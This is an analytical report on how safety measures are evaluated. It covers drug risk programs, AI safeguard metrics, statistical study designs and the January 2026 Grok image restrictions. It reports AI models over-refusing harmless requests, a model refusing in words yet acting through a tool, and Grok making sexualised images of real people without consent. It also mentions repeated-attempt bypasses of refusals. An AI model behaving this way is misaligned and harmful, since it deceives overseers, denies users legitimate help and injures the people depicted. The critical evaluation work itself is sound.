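Companies sponsored the studies behind the 82.1% figure, and they have an obvious interest in a favourable result. They may also have reached some of the verdicts themselves. The review's protocol, *Review of studies evaluating the effectiveness of risk minimisation measures* (Gardarsdottir, Scheffers and colleagues, 2019), describes a plan to classify each measure according to the conclusion of either the company or the EMA's safety committee.

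A company can also influence the result by choosing the threshold for success. Only two of the 11 surveys in Vora and colleagues' review had a threshold set in advance, which was 80% correct answers in both cases. The EMA acknowledged that this figure was subjective for one of them. In the other nine surveys, success meant that a majority of participants answered correctly, so 51% could have been enough.

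The surveys with a threshold succeeded on two of their six indicators, and those without one succeeded on 11 of 13. This is consistent with loose standards inflating success, but the evidence is weak. All four misses among the surveys with a threshold came from one survey, on the antifungal drug voriconazole, which recruited only half as many doctors as planned.

The evidence on sponsorship is better, though still indirect. Goedecke, Martirosyan and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Impact of European Union Regulatory Interventions for Minimising Risks*, analysed 12 studies that either the EMA commissioned or national regulators carried out jointly. The table compares them with the company studies, whose numbers are calculated from the published percentages.

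| Verdict on the measure | Company studies (Grupstra and colleagues) | Regulators' studies (Goedecke and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 46 | 2 |
| Effective, with variation across countries | – | 2 |
| Partially effective | – | 2 |
| Limited effectiveness | – | 4 |
| Not effective | 10 | – |
| No conclusion | 37 | 2 |
| Total | 93 | 12 |

Of the ten studies by regulators that reached a conclusion, only two found the measures effective without qualification. Sponsorship could explain part of the gap between these and the company studies. The choice of subject could too, because the regulators studied major interventions, which may be harder to make work. The regulators also graded results more finely, while the company studies had to be counted as either effective or not.

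The studies also differed in design. Eight of the regulators' 12 studies used data on how doctors prescribed or patients used the drug, while about two-thirds of the company studies relied only on newly collected data, typically from surveys. A study's design can affect its results regardless of who sponsors it. Evaluations with stronger designs have tended to find more modest or mixed effects, according to *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, a study of a safety warning about the bladder drug mirabegron. For the epilepsy drug valproate, a survey found good knowledge of the risks, but prescribing data showed that the measures had a limited effect. Isolating the effect of sponsorship would require comparing company and independent studies of the same measure with the same design, which none of these reviews did.

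Contracts can limit a sponsor's influence over the results. The drug company Otsuka paid for *Effectiveness of risk minimization measures for the use of cilostazol* but had no role in collecting or analysing the data. The researchers kept the right to publish, and Otsuka could comment on the manuscript. These terms help prevent a company from suppressing or softening a bad result. They do much less to prevent a weak design or a threshold for success that is too easy to meet, because the protocol usually settles both before there are any results.

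Most of the researchers behind the Vora and Artime reviews worked for Bayer or for a firm that runs these studies for drug companies. Their findings are unflattering to their own industry, so there is little reason to suspect that the researchers made the surveys look worse than they were.

### More studies, but not clearly better answers

The duty seems to have produced more studies. Essink and colleagues cite earlier research that found evaluations were planned for a third of the medicines authorised with additional measures from 2006 to 2015, and for 43% of those authorised from 2012 on. They found a slightly higher figure, 47%, but no clear upward trend between 2012 and 2021.

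Many of these studies arrive too late to be of much use. Essink and colleagues estimated about a 21% chance that a drug's evaluation was complete within five years of its authorisation. Of the 42 studies due by April 2022, 34 were more than three months late. The researchers suggest that companies may have little incentive to hurry, since a study can make their product look bad and offers little or no financial benefit.

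Snapshot studies had a 37% chance of being complete at five years, compared with about 10% for cohort studies, which follow a group over time. Regulators deciding whether to renew a licence at five years are therefore more likely to have the weaker evidence from snapshot studies.

The share of studies without an answer was similar in Europe and the United States. It was nearly 40% in Europe, and in the 2013 US audit the FDA's reviewers either could not tell or made no finding for 21 of 49 programs, or 43%. Favourable verdicts were far more common in Europe, at 49% against 14%, but this probably reflects the scoring more than the measures themselves. A US program had to meet all its goals, while a European study could be favourable on a question as narrow as whether doctors knew about a risk. Direct evidence on harm was scarce in Europe too, where only 20 of the 77 planned studies that Essink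 and colleagues identified included a safety outcome.

Europe has a public register, which lets outsiders see that a study exists and ask what happened to it. But the register alone has not made the results public. Mazzaglia and colleagues could find published results for only six of the 24 completed studies they reviewed.

A law that only required AI developers to evaluate their safeguards would probably have similar results. Developers would report what they can collect quickly, such as refusal rates and user surveys, and most of the reports would look favourable. To get better answers, the law would have to require a comparison, a criterion for success set in advance, and publication of the results whatever they are. The EMA's current guidance partly addresses this, but it is too early to tell whether it has improved the studies. The full evaluation of a measure introduced in August 2024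 is not due until 2028.

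## When people know the rules and break them

European companies mostly measured what doctors and patients knew, and hardly anyone checked whether better knowledge meant fewer injuries. Part of that check is possible for the US program for fast-acting fentanyl products, which produced both knowledge surveys and insurance records of what doctors prescribed. Nearly everyone surveyed knew the program's most important rule, yet about half of the patients in the insurance records had received the drug in violation of it.

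### The fentanyl program

Fentanyl is a very potent opioid. The fast-acting products are tablets, lozenges and sprays, absorbed mainly through the lining of the mouth. The FDA approved them only for breakthrough cancer pain, meaning flares of pain in people with cancer who already take opioids around the clock. These patients are opioid tolerant, because their bodies have adjusted to the drugs. Patients usually count as tolerant after a week or more on the equivalent of at least 60 mg of oral morphine a day. In someone without tolerance, any dose of these products could slow breathing enough to threaten their life.

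These medicines are a separate problem from street fentanyl. Parker (2026) reports in *Supporting Patients Prescribed Opioids in the Era of "Fentanyl Free America"* that illicit fentanyl and similar drugs account for an estimated 85% to 90% of US opioid deaths. National death counts are therefore almost useless for judging a program that covers only the prescription products.

The program began in March 2012. Before anyone could prescribe, dispense or take the drugs, they had to certify that they understood the risks and how to use the drugs properly. After five years the program had enrolled 8,151 prescribers, 42,665 pharmacies and 42,164 patients. The manufacturers surveyed each group and reported to the FDA every year. They could also warn, suspend or remove a prescriber who broke the rules.

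In *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019) analysed 4,877 pages of documents on the program that they had obtained through a freedom of information request. The table shows how many people knew that patients without tolerance must not get these drugs.

| Group | Knew the rule after one year | Knew the rule after five years | Response rate across five surveys |
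|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 86.1% | 88.4% | 4.4% |
| Prescribers | 87.4% | 91.8% | 5.8% |
| Patients | 90.6% | 89.4% | 10.4% |

The FDA and the manufacturers had agreed to count 65% correct answers as adequate understanding, so all three groups passed easily. The FDA first asked for an analysis of insurance claims in August 2015, more than three years into the program. In that analysis, 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) lacked tolerance when they received the drug. A year later the manufacturers reported separate figures for each product, ranging from 34.6% to 55.4%.

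The lowest figure in that range is for one product and the highest is for another, so the range is not a margin of error. The share for all products together should lie between them, but Rollman and colleagues could not calculate it because the FDA had blacked out the patient numbers.

### Why the surveys and the claims disagree

The surveys recorded what a small, self-selected group of people knew, and each prescriber counted once. The claims recorded what pharmacies dispensed to insured patients, so a doctor with 100 fentanyl patients counted 100 times as much as a doctor with one. In principle, a few very busy prescribers who didn't know the rules could explain the whole gap.

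After five years, 8.2% of the surveyed prescribers failed to give the right answer. If every patient without tolerance came from this group, its members would each need about six times as many fentanyl patients as other prescribers to account for even the lowest figure for the share of patients without tolerance, 34.6%. It seems more likely that many prescribers knew the rule and broke it, or did not check whether a particular patient met it. The prescribers who answered the survey may also have been better informed than the rest.

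The manufacturers counted patients as lacking opioid tolerance unless the claims data showed at least seven continuous days of a sufficient opioid dose just before the fentanyl prescription. This method could misclassify patients who paid cash for opioids or received them in hospital, and in December 2017 the FDA asked the manufacturers to validate it. But the errors would have to be large to change the finding that many patients lacked tolerance. Even if a third of the 12,916 patients classed as lacking tolerance in the four-year analysis had it, the share without it would still be 34%.

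Some doctors openly disagreed with the program. In the four-year survey, 34.2% of prescribers said they gave the drugs to opioid-tolerant patients for chronic pain unrelated to cancer. This is a lesser breach, since the label does not forbid it outright, but it goes against the mandatory training. Their most common reasons were that the drugs worked, that they worked fast and that other medicines had failed. The FDA wondered whether it was seeing "a knowledge deficit or a disagreement with how these medicines should be used," and more training can fix only a knowledge deficit.

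The program also came to rely more on what prescribers knew and less on what they did. Prescribers originally had to sign the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant." After manufacturers and doctors complained that the requirements restricted clinical judgement, the FDA replaced this with a statement that the prescriber understood the definition of tolerance. A prescriber could truthfully sign the new version even if the patient did not meet that definition. In the five-year survey, the manufacturers stopped asking prescribers whether they used the drugs for chronic non-cancer pain and instead asked whether the drugs were approved for it. 18.4% wrongly said yes, but this can't be read as an improvement on the earlier 34.2% because the question had changed.

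The enforcement figures looked even better. In 2014 the FDA asked the manufacturers to track prescriptions to patients without tolerance. The manufacturers relied on sources such as program reports and calls to the program's call centre, and found no such prescriptions. They also reported that no prescriber had been removed for inappropriate prescribing, in the same years that the claims showed thousands of apparent violations.

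The claims show that the program failed to keep these drugs from the wrong patients, but it may still have had some effect. Nobody had reported what share of patients lacked tolerance before March 2012, and the share may have been higher then. Prescription claims also don't record who overdosed. Estimating the program's effect would require tracking prescribing over time, before and after the program began.

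### Required tests that left no record

Bosentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, can damage the liver. Its safety program required doctors to attest that they had reviewed a liver test before the first prescription, and patients to attest to monthly tests after that. A tally of completed forms would presumably show almost perfect compliance.

*Adherence to risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS) requirements* (Blanchette, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) used insurance claims to check for the tests in 742 patients who started the drug between November 2001 and March 2013. Only 70.5% had a liver test on record in the 90 days before their first supply. Among patients who collected at least 12 supplies, the share with a recent test ranged from 53.2% to 64.0% across supplies. For 29.3% of all patients, fewer than half of the supplies had a matching test. A 2006 letter reminding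 doctors of the requirement made no visible difference.

The true figures could be higher, because a free clinic or a manufacturer's program may have done some tests without billing the insurer. They could also be lower, because Blanchette and colleagues assumed that every hospital stay of two days or more included a test. A test protects a patient only if the doctor reads it and acts on a bad result, and insurance claims don't record whether that happened. Three of the 742 patients were diagnosed with acute liver failure while on the drug, far too few to show whether the missing tests led to injuries.

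### Four AI measures with the same weakness

AI developers can easily produce figures like these survey scores and signed forms. Examples include the refusal rate, the filter detection rate, the number of accounts banned and the number of users who accepted the usage policy. Each measures only some of the steps by which a safeguard might reduce harm.

**Refusal rate** is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. It measures the first link, whether the safeguard is in place and working, but it can also rise because the model refuses more of everything. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) compared four very different models using one unusual kind of prompt. Their scores on harmful requests were within 0.08 of one another, but their scores on harmless requests spread across two-thirds of the range. Indiscriminate refusal can also cause harm. In *SentryBench* (2026), a set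 of simulated public-safety tasks, a more cautious setting prevented hardly any harm from attacks, and it had the highest total harm score for all three models because they failed to act on real emergencies.

A refusal in a test also doesn't guarantee a refusal in use. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed on another try. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model reaches a harmful answer by mapping many possible continuations of its text, and shows that a model that refuses can still have a substantial probability of giving a harmful answer. If a model refuses a certain request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who makes ten attempts has about a 40% chance of getting an answer. A model that can take actions may also refuse in words but carry out the forbidden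 operation anyway. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of security risks in voice-controlled agents, describes cases in which a model did this through a connected tool.

Even counting refusals can be hard. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), an automatic refusal detector agreed with an AI judge on only 52.2% of 410 cases. The kappa was 0.22, not much better than chance (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

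**Filter detection rate** is the share of harmful content that a filter flags. It also measures the first link, and as with the refusal rate, blocking everything gives a perfect score. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), one small model scored 80.3 for safety but had the worst score for usefulness, because it classified many harmless requests as harmful.

A filter can also be accurate but add very little. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) states its main finding in its title. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests by itself, and a filter flags 80 of the same 100, including 76 that the model refuses. The filter's detection rate is 80%, but it stops only four requests that the model would not have refused.

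Testers can get closer to measuring harm by checking what happens after a request gets past the filter. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counted an attack as successful if it produced a harmful answer. With no safeguard, attacks succeeded 74% of the time. Five of six simpler safeguards made no statistically significant difference to that rate, while a separate model trained to screen content cut it to 3%. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers AI systems that act in a physical environment, reports how often the safeguard fails to step in and how often the harmful result then happens. The second rate is usually lower, because many dangerous instructions fail for other reasons.

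**Accounts banned.** A count of bans measures, at most, whether a safeguard reaches the people it is meant for, and it does so only if the developer bans the right people. If bans double from 1,000 to 2,000 in a quarter, the developer may have become better at catching misuse, but misuse may also have doubled, the same 1,000 people may have returned under new names, or a looser standard may have caught honest users. A low count is just as ambiguous, as the fentanyl manufacturers' record of no removals shows. The ban counts in developers' published misuse reports are ambiguous for the same reasons. The share of banned users who stop misusing AI models would be more useful, but it is hard to measure because users who move to another product no longer appear in the developer's records.

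Developers usually require users to accept the policy before opening an account, so the share who accepted it is close to 100% regardless of how they behave afterward. This figure shows at most that the rules reached users, not that anyone read them. Someone planning fraud can accept the policy as easily as anyone else. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* gives a formal version of this problem. If a harmful user can copy whatever evidence of good intent an honest user would offer, a safeguard that relies on that evidence cannot tell them apart. A credential that is hard to copy can help if it predicts what its holder will do.

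*NOMOS* (2026) used a better measure to test a gate that blocks an AI agent's actions when they would break written company rules. The number of violations would fall if the agent stopped acting, so the study also measured the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule. In airline tasks, this share rose from 32.4% to 47.6% with the gate, though the result covers only one system under test conditions. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, that a model's scores cannot by themselves establish how it will behave in deployment.

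### The case for process indicators

Process indicators are still useful because they are quick to measure, which matters when developers replace models within months. A developer can measure a refusal rate before release, while evidence on fraud losses may arrive after the developer has replaced the model.

The surveys also help show where the safeguard failed. If the FDA had seen only the fentanyl claims, it might reasonably have ordered more training on the assumption that doctors did not know the rule. The surveys made ignorance a much less likely explanation. Even so, when the FDA's advisers met in August 2018, their recommendations included more rigorous education as well as more analysis of claims. The surveys better support analyzing claims, or having pharmacies check a patient's recent prescriptions before dispensing the drug.

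We often learn more when an early link in the chain fails than when it holds. A liver test cannot protect a patient if nobody carries it out, whatever happens later, while a completed test may or may not protect them. If a developer switches off a filter in half of its products, the filter cannot prevent harm in that half.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works out when a failure in testing is stronger evidence than a clean record. Suppose a model used to produce a harmful output once in 10,000 trials, and its developer says a new safeguard has halved the rate. By the paper's formula, a clean record in 520 trials favours the developer's claim over no improvement by only about 1.03 to 1, while a single harmful output in those trials favours no improvement by almost 2 to 1. If the original rate was one in 100, the clean record would favour the developer's claim by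 about 14 to 1. A clean record and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the original rate is about one in 750. Clean records are therefore very weak evidence about rare failures unless the number of trials is enormous, though they are good evidence about common ones.

### When an indicator can stand in for harm

How good an indicator has to be depends on who is using it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* points out that a product team that distrusts a score can run a pilot before committing, while a regulator often has to rely on evidence that companies have reason to game. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) likewise concludes that no single passing score suits every decision. A refusal rate may be good enough for choosing between two versions of a filter, even if it can't show that the filter reduces fraud.

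The indicator has to pass a stricter test to support that claim. When past safeguards changed the indicator, total harm must have changed with it by a reasonably predictable amount. Total harm includes any harm the safeguards displaced or caused.

A correlation between quiz scores and harm does not show that raising scores would reduce harm. Careful doctors may score well on a quiz and also injure fewer patients, but coaching careless doctors to pass it may not make them careful. The European evidence does not establish even a correlation. The rate of policy acceptance can't track changes in harm, because it is always near 100%.

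The relationship also has to last once people respond to the safeguard. A filter's detection rate might track fraud well in its first month and then stop tracking it as fraudsters change their methods, so an evaluator would have to keep checking the rate against actual losses. There is little sign that researchers do this. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a review of research on protecting young people who use AI, found no paper that had tested a safeguard after users had a chance to adapt to it.

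## Before-and-after studies

The fentanyl manufacturers could report how many patients lacked opioid tolerance after four years of their program, but not how many had lacked it before the program began. An evaluator with measurements from both periods can see whether anything changed. It is harder to tell whether the safeguard caused the change, because fraud, prescribing and most other outcomes also rise and fall for other reasons.

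### How an interrupted time series works

An interrupted time series is a run of regular measurements, such as monthly counts, that starts well before a safeguard and continues well after it. The evaluator fits one line to the months before and another to the months after, and compares them. The usual equation is

Y(t) = b0 + b1·t + b2·D(t) + b3·(t − T0)·D(t) + error

Y(t) is the outcome in month t, and T0 is the month when the safeguard starts. D(t) is a switch that equals 0 before T0 and 1 from T0 on. The other terms are:

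- b0, the level of the outcome when the data begin
- b1, the change per month before the safeguard
- b2, the sudden jump or drop when the safeguard starts
- b3, the difference between the monthly change after the start and the monthly change before it
- error, the part of each month's figure that the lines miss

Before T0 the switch is zero, so the model reduces to the line b0 + b1·t. Extending that line past T0 gives the counterfactual. The estimated effect in any later month is the fitted value minus the counterfactual, which equals b2 + b3·(t − T0).

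In an invented example, a developer starts checking users' identities in month 24. Scam reports involving its model were at 400 a month when the data began and had been rising by 10 each month, so the old trend would give 640 in month 24. The actual figure is 540, which is 100 lower, and reports then rise by only 5 each month. In month 36 there are 600 reports, compared with 760 on the old trend, so the estimated effect that month is 160 fewer reports.

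Comparing plain averages would suggest the opposite, that the check made things worse. Reports averaged 515 a month in the two years before the check and about 568 in the year after it.

Figures from neighbouring months also tend to be similar. A simple regression treats them as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Researchers usually correct for this and for seasonal patterns.

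### What breaks the projection

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the identity check, and data from after T0 cannot confirm that. If banks start delaying large transfers in the same month the check begins, b2 includes the effect of both.

People may also react before the start date. If fraudsters expect the check and leave early, fraud starts falling before the check begins, which makes the check look less effective than it was. They may instead rush to finish their scams, which raises fraud in the last months before the check and makes it look more effective.

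Gradual rollouts make it unclear when a safeguard took effect. If a filter covers a tenth of accounts in its first month and all of them by the sixth, any drop in harm will be spread over those months, and the statistical model may fit it as a change in slope or miss it. Researchers can exclude the rollout months if they know when the rollout began and ended.

Changes in how a developer records misuse can look like changes in users' behaviour. If a developer installs a better misuse detector along with a new filter, it may record more misuse even though the true amount has fallen.

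Before-and-after studies can also mislead when a company introduces a safeguard because harm is unusually high. Extreme peaks tend to subside whatever anyone does, so researchers can credit the safeguard with a decline that would have happened anyway. This is probably common with AI, since public outcry often prompts new restrictions.

### Fentanyl prescribing in Medicare

*Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to the fast-acting fentanyl program. The study used insurance claims from 2010 to 2014 from the drug plan of Medicare, the US program for older and some disabled people. The claims covered 99,601 prescriptions for 10,472 patients. The fentanyl program started in March 2012, so the data covered 26 months before it and 34 after. The researchers excluded three products from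 their prescription counts because those products already had their own programs.

| Outcome | Trend before | Change at the start | Trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-acting fentanyl prescriptions per 100,000 members | Down 1.0% a month | Down 26.7% | Up 2.0% a month |
| All opioid prescriptions per 100,000 members | Flat | No significant change | Down 0.36% a month |
| Share of fentanyl prescriptions for patients without cancer | Down 0.29% a month | No significant change | No significant change in trend |
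| Share of first fentanyl prescriptions for patients without known opioid tolerance | No significant trend | Down 22.5% | Down 1.98% a month |

The percentages in the table are relative. Before the program, an average of 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance, and the 22.5% drop was about six percentage points.

This is the best evidence that the program improved prescribing. The manufacturers found that about half of patients lacked tolerance years later, but they used a stricter definition of tolerance. Fleischman and colleagues counted patients as tolerant if their average dose was high enough over any of five periods, from the previous seven days to the previous 90. Neither percentage is reliable as an absolute level, but a trend can still be informative, because a definition that is too loose by the same amount every month distorts the level much more than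 the change.

The drop in total prescribing is also fairly convincing. Opioid prescribing in general did not fall at the same time, so a sudden move away from all opioids is unlikely to explain it. Doctors had some warning, since the FDA approved the program in December 2011. If some of them cut back in January and February, the model's estimate of the drop is slightly too low.

The later rise is much harder to interpret. Prescribing stayed low for about a year and then climbed back to near its old level, so the single line the model fits to those 34 months describes neither period well. The climb coincided with a surge in prescriptions for Subsys, a fentanyl spray. Its manufacturer reportedly used aggressive and possibly illegal sales methods and guided doctors and patients through the program's requirements. The program's effect may have worn off, or it may have persisted while the sales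 campaign increased prescribing. The number of prescribers fell at the start and stayed down, so those who remained must have been writing more prescriptions each.

There is less evidence that the program steered the drugs towards the patients they were approved for. Prescriptions fell by about 27% both for patients with cancer and for those without. When the researchers counted a cancer diagnosis from any year of the study, not just the year of the prescription, the share of prescriptions going to patients without cancer dropped by 7.2% at the start but then began to rise. This result deserves little weight because it depends so much on how cancer patients are defined. The study also did not measure overdoses, so it is evidence about behaviour rather than harm.

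### Valproate and pregnancy

Valproate treats epilepsy and bipolar disorder. More than 10% of children exposed to it in the womb have a malformation, and 30% to 40% have developmental or behavioural disorders. European regulators strengthened their warnings in 2014 but found that many women were still uninformed. In March 2018 they recommended a pregnancy prevention program that includes pregnancy tests, effective contraception and a yearly review by a specialist.

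*Impact of 2018 EU Risk Minimisation Measures and Revised Pregnancy Prevention Programme* (Abtahi, Pajouheshnia and colleagues, 2023), funded by the European Medicines Agency, examined the program's results. It used medical records on 9.7 million women and girls aged 12 to 55, of whom 69,533 had taken valproate between 2010 and 2020. Countries started the program at different times, so the researchers gave each database its own start month and excluded the rest of the rollout from the model. Denmark's data ended in 2018, too soon after the program started to fit a trend line for the period that followed.

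| Database | Women using valproate, compared with projection | Use covered by recorded contraception, compared with projection | Pregnancies per 1,000 monthly users, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuscany | −7.7% | Too little data | 0.70, then 0.27 |
| Spain | −11.3% | −6.5% (not significant) | 0.48, then 0.13 |
| Netherlands | −3.1% (not significant) | +12.0% | 0.34, then 0 |
| United Kingdom | −5.9% | −26.6% | 1.13, then 5.07 |

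Abtahi and colleagues concluded that the measures had a small impact. The number of women taking valproate fell below the projection in three of the four places, but the number starting it did not change significantly in any of them. The UK result also depended on which years were included. The decline was no longer significant when the researchers used only data from January 2015 to February 2020 to limit the influence of the 2014 warnings and the pandemic.

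Recorded contraception never covered more than a quarter of valproate use in any month, partly because none of the databases captured over-the-counter contraceptives and the researchers could not count condoms or vasectomies. The databases held even fewer records of the program's pregnancy tests. Klungel, Sturkenboom and colleagues (2022) report in *Impact of EU label changes and revised pregnancy prevention programme*, a summary of the same research, that these records were too limited to model.

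Pregnancies are the closest of these outcomes to harm, but the evidence on them is the weakest. The published rates are averages for the two periods, with no projection of the earlier trend. The Dutch data include 27 pregnancies before the program and none after, when the old rate would have produced about four. After the first few years, the Dutch data also came mainly from a birth registry, which missed many pregnancies that ended early. That change in recording would lower the rate on its own.

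The UK rate more than quadrupled. The researchers suspect an artefact, because the UK database was losing patients, so the rate was based on fewer and fewer users. This does not seem to explain the whole increase, because losing patients does not raise the rate if pregnancies disappear from the data as fast as users do. The database recorded about two such pregnancies a month both before and after the program, while the number of recorded users fell by more than three-quarters. Either the two counts came to cover different women, or the rate really rose.

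Valproate use had been falling in most of these places since 2010, so a weak result in 2018 also doesn't mean that doctors ignored the danger. Similarly, Karlsson Lind, Komen and colleagues (2018), in *Valproic acid utilization among girls and women in Stockholm*, found that fewer women with psychiatric disorders started the drug after the 2014 warning, but that there was no effect among women with epilepsy, probably because the decline in that group had begun long before. Someone who only compared average use before and after the warning would have attributed that decline to it.

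### The Grok restrictions of January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok's account to alter photos of real people, mostly women, by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. The account posted the results for anyone to see.

X responded with two safeguards. On 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, it limited the account's image tool to paying subscribers. A few days later it announced that it had blocked the account from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, for all users including paying subscribers (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

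The most direct before-and-after evidence comes from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics. The nonprofit found that 53% of about 20,000 images the account generated between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. The share was below 10% on 13 and 14 January.

Journalists and campaigners measured the surge in other ways. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the images using data from an analytics company and classified a sample with AI models. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) extrapolates from a random sample. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives a researcher's count for one day.

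| Dates | What was measured on X | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | All images posted by Grok | 311,762 | Conger and colleagues |
| 31 December–8 January | All images posted by Grok | More than 4.4 million | Conger and colleagues |
| 25 December–1 January | Share showing people in minimal attire | 53% | AI Forensics |
| 29 December–8 January | Share that was sexualised | About 65% | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
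| 1–7 January | Share that was sexualised and showed women | At least 41% | Conger and colleagues |
| 24 hours in early January | Sexualised images per hour | About 6,700 | Bloomberg |
| 13–14 January | Share showing people in minimal attire | Below 10% | AI Forensics |

The three shares from around the New Year differ partly because they are based on different definitions. Only the two AI Forensics figures use the same measure before and after the restrictions, and two readings are far too few to fit an equation with four unknowns. Comparing those two figures directly assumes that nothing would have changed without the restrictions.

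The share can also fall without the number of such images falling. If the share drops from 53% to 9% while the total grows sixfold, the number stays about the same, and the total had just grown fourteenfold. The number on X very probably did fall, though. Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the account's output. Even at the peak total of nearly 600,000 images a day, a share below 10% would mean fewer than 60,000 such images a day, compared with their conservative estimate of about 200,000 a day in early January. It is less clear whether the number fell below its level before the surge.

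The paywall also changed who was using the tool. Verified users, most of whom pay for X, made 22% of the images before the paywall and nearly all of them after. Suppose that 10% of verified users' images showed people in minimal attire, and 65% of everyone else's did. The overall share would be 53%, and removing everyone else would cut it to 10% even if Grok treated each request as before. The two groups probably didn't differ that much. But the paywall was itself a safeguard, so the figures don't measure the effect of the block on revealing edits alone.

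The dates raise the same doubt. X announced the block on 14 January, or 15 January in AI Forensics' timeline, so the low reading came at least partly before the announcement. X said it had already taken the measures but didn't say when they began. The block may have been working by the 13th, or the paywall and public pressure may have caused most of the drop by then. French authorities had opened an investigation, Musk had threatened consequences for users who made illegal content, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. There is better evidence from after the announcement that the block itself had some effect. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis, although it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

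The most serious problem is that the restrictions came during a spike in interest that might have faded within weeks without them. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. A straight line through the average daily totals for the nine days before that post and the nine days starting with it would project about 1.4 million images a day by 22 January. If the craze had ended completely, the figure would have been closer to the earlier 35,000. The restrictions look extremely effective if the first figure is right, but might have done almost nothing if the second is. More data from after the restrictions would not settle this, because it can't show what would have happened without them.

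### Grok's own website and app

All these figures cover only the public account on X. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that when X introduced the paywall, the standalone Grok app still let people make images without a subscription. CIR's *Grok'd*, an analysis by a group of online investigators, adds that the website did not require a login. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity and was far more explicit than the images on X.

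Reuters reporters tested Grok after the new curbs, using photos of themselves and their colleagues. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, often after the reporters had warned that the person did not consent. The drop could easily be due to chance. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or nearly the same requests. The tests show that Grok could still produce such images, but they don't measure how often people used it to do so.

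No one has shown how many users moved from X to the app or website, or to other companies' tools. Some of these moves would still have reduced harm, because the public account posted most of its images as replies under the victims' own posts. An image made in private may never reach the person in it or their friends, though the maker can still share it.

Later reports provide little of the missing evidence. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit content still on Grok's platform. Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Such examples can disprove a claim that the problem is solved, but they can't show whether or how much it has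 shrunk.

There appears to be no public count of sexualised Grok images that runs from before the surge to well after the restrictions. X has made one difficult to produce. It rejected AlgorithmWatch's request for data with a standard text that it had also used to reject many others, according to the group's *Sexualized images on X*. Court cases may eventually reveal some figures. In November 2026, two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

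X and xAI could produce a much better estimate from their own records. They would need daily image counts from the public account, the app and the website, classified the same way and starting well before December, and the exact time each restriction took effect. Tracking only users who were already paying before the paywall would remove the effect of changes in who used the tool. Counting the people depicted as well as the images would bring the measure closer to harm, because the harm from 50 images depends partly on whether they show one woman or 50.

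## Comparison groups and displacement

Counts of Grok's images before and after its restrictions could not show how fast the craze would have faded by itself. A comparison group of people, places or products without the safeguard can help estimate what would have happened otherwise. The method works only if both groups would have followed the same path without the safeguard, and if the safeguard does not affect the comparison group. Displacement can violate the second condition by moving harm into the comparison group.

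### Difference-in-differences

A difference-in-differences study compares the change where a safeguard applies with the change over the same period where it doesn't. In an invented example, a developer introduces an identity check in one region. Scams involving its model fall from 100 a month to 70 there, and from 100 to 90 in a region without the check. This suggests that scams in the first region would have fallen by 10 a month anyway, so the check prevented an estimated 20 a month involving the model. If fraudsters carry out 15 of those 20 with other tools instead, the net reduction in harm is five scams a month, assuming the check itself harms nobody.

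Researchers usually get the estimate from a regression:

Y = a + b·G + c·P + d·G·P + error

Y is the number of scams. G is 1 in the region with the check and 0 in the comparison region. P is 1 after the check begins and 0 before. The term a is the number of scams in the comparison region before the check begins, b is the difference between the regions at that point, c is the change over time that both regions share, and d is the effect of the check, which is −20 here.

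The main assumption is that, without the check, outcomes in both regions would have changed by the same amount (parallel trends). Researchers test this by looking at whether the two regions had similar trends before the check began. Similar earlier trends make the assumption more plausible, but something else could still affect only one region in the month the check begins.

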